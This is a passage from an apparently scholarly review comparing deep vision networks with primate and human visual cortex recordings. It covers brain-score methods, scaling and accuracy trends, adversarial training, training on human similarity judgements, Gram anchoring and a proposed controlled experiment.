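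Most of these recordings come from the ventral stream, a series of areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, where neurons respond to simple properties such as edges, through V2 and V4 to IT cortex.

The most common score measures how well a network's activations predict the recorded responses. Let X be a table of activations with one row per photograph, and Y the table of responses to the same photographs. Researchers look for the table of weights W that minimises

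‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. A layer with 2,048 activations could fit almost any responses to 1,000 photographs, so researchers test the weights on photographs they left out of the fitting. They usually repeat this for many layers and report the best one.

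A neuron's response to the same photograph varies between viewings, so even a perfect model would make errors. Researchers estimate the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well repeated recordings agree, and often divide the model's score by it. Some studies report a correlation, while others report the share of variation that the model explains, which is roughly the correlation squared, so a score of 0.50 in one paper may correspond to 0.25 in another.

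The alternative is to use RSA or CKA, with the brain recordings in place of a second network. These methods compare the activations as they are, whereas a linear map can amplify a weak signal or discard a strong one.

### A plateau under controlled training

Existing models differ in many ways at once, so for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained over 600 networks themselves. They varied the size of ResNets, ViTs and other architectures. They also varied the number of training images, from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs of everyday objects.

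They compared the networks with electrode recordings from macaques, covering 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2, and 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT. For each area, they fitted a linear map on 90% of the images and tested it on the rest. They also compared the networks' patterns of confusion with those of primates on 240 images. Two curves summarise the results:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

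brain: S = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

S is the score as a share of its ceiling, and C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations. According to these curves, raising the computation from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations improves the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.54 but the brain score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The curves also imply that the brain score cannot exceed 0.48 with any amount of computation.

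The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but extremely slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation, so perfect agreement is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The rise also seems to conflict with the finding that the errors of wider SimCLR networks were no more human-like. One possible reason is that Gokce and Schrimpf included networks trained on a single image per category, so much of the improvement may come from very weak networks becoming competent.

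Adding training images helped more than enlarging the networks. The predicted ceiling was 0.44 for enlarging the networks alone, 0.48 for adding ImageNet photographs and 0.50 for adding EcoSet photographs. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times as much computation is to train on about five times as many images with twice as many parameters. The kind of image also mattered, since networks trained on Places365, which contains only scenes, scored below the curves for the general collections.

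Extra computation improved the match to V1 and V2 least, and the match to IT more. ResNets and EfficientNets matched the recordings fairly well even before training, so part of a brain score comes from the architecture rather than learned features.

### A decline among the most accurate models

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that as ImageNet accuracy rose, even the best-matching networks predicted neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex less well. They began with 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark, and found the same trend in three sets of IT recordings.

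The researchers then tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys with 32-electrode arrays in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but many times and in different positions, so the researchers could locate the parts of a photograph that drove the neurons. They fitted linear maps and tested them on a photograph left out of the fitting. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. Neither self-supervised nor adversarial training removed the trend.

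The maps also suggest a reason for the decline. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. Fourteen photographs are too few to represent the visual world, but the three Brain-Score datasets used other images and showed the same decline.

In a follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. They also tested hundreds of networks from a public library, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. EVA-02, one of four networks that beat people on a corrected version of the ImageNet test, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

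The researchers divided these networks into a less accurate and a more accurate group. In the less accurate group, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with better IT predictions. In the more accurate group, no design choice, including size, depth, architecture and the variety of training data, explained the differences in how well the networks predicted IT. Extra capability had therefore stopped helping, but the analysis did not identify which design change caused the decline.

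The graphs make the decline look more certain than it is, because their trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. Once a line passes the network with the highest brain score, it can only go down, so the evidence for a decline is how far the line falls and how the other networks behave. Linsley and colleagues report that the correlation between accuracy and brain score turned negative past 70% accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the line. Qian and colleagues found a similar trend in macaques using decision variable correlation, so the decline does not depend entirely on linear maps.

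### Small gains in scans of people

Three studies of human brains found that stronger models match them better. The best controlled, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026), trained versions of DINOv3 from scratch, so distillation cannot explain similarities between models of different sizes. It then used ridge regression to predict fMRI scans of eight people and MEG recordings of four.

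The average fMRI correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest model, which has 21 million parameters, to 0.101, 0.105 and then 0.107 for a model with 1.1 billion. These figures are low partly because they average over many voxels, including poorly predicted ones. The gain is statistically reliable but small for a fiftyfold increase in size, and it came mainly from late areas, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex. This comparison left out the full DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters. Elsewhere the paper reports an average of 0.09 for that model, lower than the smallest model's, although the two averages may come from different layers or voxels.

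Training tripled the full model's average correlation from 0.03 to 0.09, a much larger effect than that of model size. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of its training. It matched V1 and V2 early but took much longer to match the prefrontal areas. Across 15 areas, distance from V1 correlated at 0.91 with the time the model needed to reach half its final match. The model also tended to take longer to match brain areas that mature late in people.

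To test the effect of the training images, Raugel and colleagues kept the architecture, size and objective the same and trained networks on 10 million ordinary photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. All three kinds of image improved the match to the brain, but ordinary photographs improved it most, even in V1. The researchers acknowledge that the other two networks may have scored lower because the people in the scanner also looked at ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to those networks.

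Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 fully trained vision models with human fMRI. ImageNet accuracy correlated with brain similarity at 0.53, so it accounts for about 28% of the variation in similarity among models. Transformers scored slightly higher on similarity than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. The researchers measured similarity with CKA, which can rise simply because a layer is wider, so differences in layer width may account for some of the correlation.

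In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced each network's activations to 300 directions to limit the effect of width, then fitted a linear map from these to the same collection of human scans that Shen and colleagues used. More accurate models again matched the brain better, so a bias in CKA cannot explain all the positive results. In some late visual areas, the median model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

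### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The table lists the main differences between the six studies.

| Study | Brain data | Areas | Models | Measure | Match in stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gokce and Schrimpf | macaques, electrodes | V1, V2, V4, IT | over 600, trained for the study | linear map | rises, then levels off |
| Linsley and colleagues (2023) | monkeys, electrodes | IT | 135 finished models | linear map | falls |
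| Linsley and colleagues (2025) | monkeys, electrodes | IT | hundreds of finished models | linear map | rises, then falls |
| Raugel and colleagues | people, fMRI and MEG | V1 to prefrontal cortex | DINOv3, 21M to 1.1B parameters in the size test | linear map | rises slightly |
| Shen and colleagues | people, fMRI | whole cortex | 594, with 1.3M to 1,014M parameters | CKA | rises |
| Yu and colleagues | people, fMRI | mainly visual cortex | finished models of varying accuracy | linear map | rises |

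The range of models tested could explain much of the conflict. For example, if five networks have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and brain scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, the correlation is 0.78 even though the score falls above 70% accuracy. A positive correlation across 594 models is therefore compatible with a plateau or a mild decline among the most accurate. Shen and colleagues found diminishing returns, but they also report that brain similarity keeps increasing as accuracy approaches its limit, a finding that conflicts with the monkey recordings.

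The difference between monkeys and people is a less likely cause. *Monkey See, Model Knew* compared the brain responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs, and found very similar patterns in how well different models predicted the responses of each species. But some models were trained on images, some on text and some on both, so the comparison does not directly test whether accuracy has the same effect in both species.

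The type of recording may matter more. A voxel averages over many neurons, so it may preserve a broad difference between animals and vehicles but lose what distinguishes one neuron from its neighbours. Stronger networks could then predict voxels better but individual neurons worse. The brain areas also differed, since the monkey recordings in the 2023 study came from face-selective parts of IT, while some of DINOv3's largest gains were in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the same weak and strong networks on both kinds of recording, using the same photographs and brain areas.

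Differences in training may explain why the match levelled off in one set of monkey studies and fell in the other. Gokce and Schrimpf used similar recipes and data for most of their networks, whereas the most accurate finished models often combine new recipes with very large web datasets. Web data can reduce the match. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, two convolutional architectures predicted neurons' responses better after training on ImageNet than on CLIP's 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images. This fits the view that objective and data matter more than capability, and suggests that "more data" should not be treated as one factor.

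Whether a study finds a plateau or a decline also depends partly on its analysis. Gokce and Schrimpf modelled similarity to the brain with a curve that can only rise towards a ceiling, so their fit could not have shown a decline.

### Different networks with nearly the same score

Brain scores may also fail to distinguish between strong networks. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) found that many models predict human fMRI responses about equally well even though their representations clearly differ. They suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

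The preprint *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models* describes 224 models chosen so that the researchers could vary one property at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers got nearly equal scores, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained on images with captions. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that the variety of the training images had the most consistent effect.

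Höfling and colleagues developed a stricter test, comparing 47 image and video models with fMRI scans of ten people who had watched over 1,000 three-second videos. As a reference, they measured how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. With linear maps, the best models matched or exceeded this reference in almost all of the 19 visual areas, so this method could hardly detect further improvement. With RSA, the models remained below the reference.

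Predicting a person's scan as well as one other person's scan does is a fairly easy reference to match, because both scans contain noise. Averaging nine people's scans before predicting the tenth person's removes much of that noise and gives a considerably higher reference. A model that matches the single-person reference may therefore still miss much of what happens in the brain.

The stricter test measures how a model that matches one area relates to all the others. Suppose activity in one person's V1 scores 1.0 against another person's V1, 0.6 against V4 and 0.2 against a late area, while a model layer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 against the same three areas. The layer matches V1 well but V4 even better, whereas the first person's V1 matches the other person's V1 best. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.5.

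Such patterns were very similar from one person to another, but no model matched people's patterns as closely as people matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video models, scored highest on average under both measures but reproduced the patterns of most brain areas poorly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can predict brain activity well without working as the brain does.

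This test also has a weakness, because a correlation ignores the size of the differences. A layer that scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 in the example would match V1's pattern perfectly, although it barely distinguishes the three areas. The patterns also agreed with the known physical connections between areas more than expected by chance in only six of the 19 areas, so their biological meaning is clearer for some areas than for others.

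### What a brain score reveals about features

A high score from a linear map shows that a layer contains information about what drives the recorded neurons, but not that any single unit has the same role as a neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to fur and not to wheels. If a network has a separate unit for fur, the map can use that unit alone. The rotated network in the earlier example represents fur as (0.7, 0.7) and a wheel as (−0.7, 0.7), so the map can recover the same signal by giving both units a weight of 0.7. Both networks predict the neuron equally well, but the rotated one has no unit that detects only fur.

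The brain score also measures little of what else a network represents. As in model stitching, the map can leave out any feature that doesn't help predict neural responses, including patterns that people cannot see. A network could therefore gain many such features and keep its brain score, as long as it kept the features it shares with the neurons. The map can also use a feature that the brain doesn't use but that tends to appear with one it does.

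RSA and CKA do not reweight the activations, but their scores depend on how strongly a network represents each feature. According to *Representation Biases*, networks represent some features more strongly than others because the features differ in complexity or in how common they are in the training data. If texture accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations, RSA and CKA mainly compare the layer's representation of texture with brain activity, even if the network's answers depend on a weaker shape signal.

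A network may need only a few broad features to score well on similarity to the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) kept fewer than ten dimensions of each network, the ones it shares most widely with other networks, and the networks' similarity to human brain scans hardly changed. Two networks can therefore score alike because both separate animals from vehicles, even if they differ in hundreds of finer features.

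Examining what drives the responses gives more direct evidence about features. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranked object categories by how strongly parts of human IT cortex and late network layers prefer them, and found only moderate agreement between the two. A small set of mainly semantic properties (what an object is) explained the brain's preferences, while explaining the networks' preferences required a larger set of mostly visual properties (how an object looks).

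## Whether human-like features can be trained in, and at what cost

In most finished models, accuracy rose together with size, data and new training methods, so comparing them cannot show which of these changed the features, but experiments that retrain a network can. Researchers have made networks more human-like by training them to withstand tiny changes to images and by training them on human similarity judgements. Only the first method clearly reduces accuracy. For both methods, there is much less evidence that people understand the resulting features better.

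### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training photographs. Adversarial training uses the loss after the most damaging small change to each photograph:

min_θ E[ max_δ L_θ(x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, and δ is a change to the photograph's pixels. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner maximum represents searching for a damaging change, and the outer minimum represents adjusting the weights.

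Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50s this way with an ε of 3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about 0.008, or 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For each photograph, the search started from a random change and took seven steps that increased the loss, staying within the limit. Because each adjustment of the weights requires seven search steps, this training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

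In the earlier example of ear shape and a faint pixel pattern, an adversary can reverse the sign of the pattern measure, so giving it any weight lowers accuracy under attack. The best classifier against this adversary uses the ears alone, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 99% to 84%. A network that gives up useful invisible patterns should therefore lose accuracy on unaltered photographs.

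### Why robust features look meaningful

Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one photograph until a network's penultimate layer responded almost identically to it and a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the adjusted image still looked like the first photograph, but with an adversarially trained network it resembled the second. The adversarially trained network gave this result even when the researchers started from random noise, and when the second photograph showed a kind of object absent from the training set. Bringing that network's activations close to the target took much larger changes than those used in training, so the training had affected more than the network's response to tiny changes.

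The researchers also adjusted images to activate single units as strongly as possible. The resulting images were mostly meaningless to people in ordinary networks, but in robust networks they showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. Each unit's pattern was the same whatever the starting image, and it also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. Researchers usually need extra constraints to make such images look natural, which makes it hard to tell what comes from the network, but the robust networks needed no such constraints.

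A likely reason is that in an ordinary network, the search can activate a unit by adding a pattern too faint to see. In a robust network, tiny changes have little effect, so only visible patterns activate the unit strongly. But a clear picture doesn't prove that a unit responds to only one feature, because a unit that responds to both stripes and red limbs could still produce a clear picture of stripes.

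Engstrom and colleagues relied on their own judgment of the pictures. In the later two-choice experiment, adversarial training made synthetic images more helpful to participants but gave no clear advantage when they saw photographs. Adversarial training therefore makes features easier to visualize, but it is not clear that it makes them easier to understand.

### The price in accuracy

The networks trained by Engstrom and colleagues lost far more accuracy on the full ImageNet than on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes.

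| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, unaltered photographs | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet, after an attack | 4.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, unaltered photographs | 76.1% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet, after an attack | 0.1% | 35.2% |

Restricted ImageNet merges 118 kinds of dog into one class. A plausible explanation for the gap is that a network can tell dogs from cats by robust features but needs finer patterns to tell similar breeds apart.

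The loss is not always this large. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces results from a survey by Liu and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced a ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.7% to 73.4%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.7% on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, but fell from 11.3% to 8.8% on natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. These figures do not show that transformers lose less accuracy than convolutional networks, because the loss also depends on how much the adversary may change each image.

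Adversarial training changes what individual units respond to without changing the architecture or the original photographs. This supports the view that the training signal matters more than capability. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy, which suggests that some patterns people cannot see are useful. That supports part of the rival view that capability leads away from human features.

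### From human choices to ten million generated ones

Training on human judgements need not have the same drawback. The neural harmonizer had already made networks rely on image regions more like those people choose, without reducing accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead used the odd-one-out task to change how networks represent similarities between whole images.

The researchers had 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, but these covered only 1,854 photographs. They therefore trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices, then used it to judge many more images.

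1. They took SigLIP So400m and left its weights unchanged. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, to its representations so that its odd-one-out choices would match people's. A penalty kept the map close to uniform scaling, which preserves each image's nearest neighbours. Agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the estimated maximum is 66.7%.
2. They applied the adjusted teacher to ImageNet's training photographs and grouped these into clusters of similar images. They then drew 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
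3. For each set, they converted the teacher's three pairwise similarities into probabilities with softmax.
4. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values.

If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs and s₁, s₂ and s₃ the student's, the main loss for one set is

Σ_i t_i log(t_i / s_i)

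Suppose the teacher gives a cat and a dog a similarity of 3, and gives each a similarity of 1 to a van. Softmax turns these values into probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The student has to learn both that the van is the odd one out and how clear that choice is. The teacher learned how clear such choices are from people's single choices and from estimates of how divided people would be over each set.

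### Gains at coarse and fine levels

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. Coarse sets showed images from three different categories, and fine sets showed three images from one category. The table gives agreement with the majority choice. For "Linear map", the researchers adjusted the student's final representation without changing its weights. "Unadjusted teacher" is a control in which the student copied SigLIP without any human judgements.

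| Student | Coarse, original | Coarse, linear map | Coarse, unadjusted teacher | Coarse, full method | Fine, original | Fine, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 40.1% | 46.3% | 58.8% | 67.1% | 51.3% | 58.9% |
| Supervised ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% | 40.8% | 59.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% |
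| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

An individual agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time on coarse sets and 65.9% on fine ones. The students could exceed the coarse figure because the majority's choice is easier to predict than one person's.

The control matters most for the supervised networks. The ViT-B gained 32 points on coarse sets, 20 from copying SigLIP and only about 12 from the human judgements. Copying the unadjusted teacher made DINOv2's agreement worse, so the human judgements were essential there. The gains on fine sets are more surprising, because the original human choices compared different kinds of object. The researchers suggest that these gains came from combining broad human distinctions with the teacher's own fine structure.

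The three supervised ViTs were trained on the same labelled photographs. Before the additional training, the larger models agreed with people less than the smaller ones did on both coarse and fine sets. Afterwards, the larger models agreed more on coarse sets. The effect of size therefore depended on the training objective, which supports the third view more directly than a comparison of unrelated models does.

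The students also became uncertain about the same sets as people. On coarse sets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The students were not trained on response times, so this is evidence that the method captured more than people's final answers.

Greater general capability may bring some of the same improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that processes both images and text, agreed with people on 55.0% of the coarse sets, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 61.3%. This fits the convergence view, but the comparison covers only two models, which may also differ in training. Both scored lower than every student trained with the full method.

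### Which tasks gained and which lost

Accuracy did not generally fall. When the researchers trained linear probes with a single labelled photograph per class, the full method improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The student models also did better on tests that showed different varieties of a class from those in training, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. On photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points.

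The gains were smaller on corrupted images and on artistic renditions, where SigLIP models became slightly worse. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, gained little accuracy or lost some on the ImageNet variants designed to test robustness. Models that already perform well may therefore have less to gain.

Most of the improvement from a single example per class did not come from human judgements, since students of the unadjusted teacher gained nearly as much. The adjusted teacher still did better in 80 of 110 comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of human alignment need not reduce accuracy, but weaker evidence that it greatly increases accuracy.

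The results also depend on the training method. When the researchers trained two networks directly on the human choices, the networks' ImageNet accuracy with one example per class fell below its original level in almost every setting. These networks also matched people less well than the students did, because they overfitted the small set of photographs. A loss of accuracy after training on human data may therefore come from a poor method rather than a conflict between human-likeness and performance.

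### New features or a new arrangement?

The linear-map column helps separate these possibilities. In SigLIP ViT-B, a linear map raised coarse agreement almost as much as retraining the whole network. Much of the necessary information was already there, and the map only had to give it more weight. In the supervised ViT-B, the map added 5 points and retraining added 32, so retraining must have changed the network's computations more deeply. This fits the argument that training on class labels does little to make a network keep information about how different classes are related.

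Training changed the arrangement of images in ways that people can recognise. The original ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the trained version placed them closer to other animals. Models that had organised images differently also became more alike, which agrees with the rise in universality that Mahner and colleagues found after training on human judgements. This convergence was caused by a shared teacher rather than greater capability.

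These results don't show that single units or sparse autoencoder features became clearer. The loss depends only on inner products between the representations of whole images, so it would not change if a rotation mixed features that had separate units. The early layers seem to have changed little. When the researchers used the first five layers to judge distorted image patches, scores changed by less than two points on every type of distortion.

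The features are still worth testing directly. Colin and colleagues suggest training on odd-one-out choices because they found a link between coarse agreement and understandable features. Repeating their pointing task on a student before and after its additional training would show whether that link is causal. The students of the unadjusted teacher would be the right control.

### Keeping patches distinct in DINOv3

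Siméoni and colleagues introduced Gram anchoring in DINOv3 to repair patch features that long training had made worse for segmentation. It acts on the patches within an image rather than on whole images. Classification can succeed with a good summary of the whole image, but segmentation needs the features of patches on a dog to differ from those of patches on the grass behind it.

A Gram matrix is the same kind of table as the kernels used to compare networks, with patches in place of images. Let X hold the current patch representations of one image, each scaled to length 1, and let G hold those from an earlier state of the network. The added loss is

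‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

An image with 196 patches has a table of 196 × 196 similarities. If the similarity between a patch on a dog's nose and a patch of grass rises from 0.2 to 0.7, each of the pair's two entries adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss. The patches' features can still change, as long as their similarities stay close to the earlier values.

Gram anchoring could help people locate features because it can keep training from making all the patches nearly alike. Suppose two patch representations of length 1 have a similarity of c, and a feature's strength in a patch is the dot product of the patch's representation with a direction, also of length 1. The feature's strengths in the two patches can then differ by at most √(2 − 2c), which is 1.26 when c = 0.2 but only 0.2 when c = 0.98. If all the patches were nearly alike, no feature could be strong on the nose and weak on the grass. But Gram anchoring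 does not force a feature to be local or to have one meaning. Rotating all the patch representations together would leave the loss at zero.

DINOv3 is more interpretable than DINOv2, and Colin and colleagues consider this consistent with DINOv3's use of Gram anchoring, an objective that promotes local features. But the two models also differ in other ways, such as patch size and the model from which Meta distilled them. The supervised ViT-B was more interpretable than DINOv3 even though it was trained without Gram anchoring, so the objective is not necessary for interpretable features.

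The two models' nearly equal ImageNet accuracy shows no sign of a large trade-off, but Colin and colleagues say that this needs a direct test. Researchers could continue training one DINOv3 checkpoint with and without Gram anchoring, for the same number of steps, and compare accuracy and interpretability. Until then, DINOv3 is only weak evidence that the training objective determines how interpretable a model's features are.

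### The missing experiment

The closest existing experiment is the brain study by Raugel and colleagues, who varied the size of DINOv3 in one set of networks and the type of image in another. They did not vary the objective or measure how well people understood the features. Because they varied size and image type separately, the study also cannot show whether larger networks benefit more from ordinary photographs.

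A fuller experiment would use one architecture, such as a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and vary three things independently.

| Factor | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Size | ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L |
| Objective | class labels, images alone, and captions |
| Data | two amounts of images from each of two sources, one narrow and one varied |

All combinations would require 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 networks, or 108 with three random starts each. Every photograph would need both a label and a caption, so the objectives could use the same images. None of the networks should be distilled from another, since a shared teacher could make them alike.

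People would then point to and describe features from the middle and last layers of each network. The researchers should choose features that matter for several tasks, not only ImageNet classification, and include a control with uninformative examples. These tests would be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each to test six models, so participants for 36 networks would cost about $8,000 at the same rate. Training the networks would be the main expense.

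Saving each network at several stages of training would help separate the effects of capability and size, because networks could then be compared at equal accuracy. Suppose networks trained on labels have a pointing score of 75 at 70% accuracy and 76 at 80%, while networks trained on images alone score 65 and 66 at those accuracies. The score would then differ by ten points between objectives but by only one point between accuracy levels, as the third view predicts. A steep rise with accuracy under every objective would favour convergence, and a steep fall would favour the view that capability leads away from human-like features.

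The researchers could then retrain some of the networks, adding human judgements, adversarial changes or Gram anchoring one at a time. This design might still miss effects that appear only in models with billions of parameters. But if the same objective produced clearer features at all three sizes and on both sources of images, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to capability.
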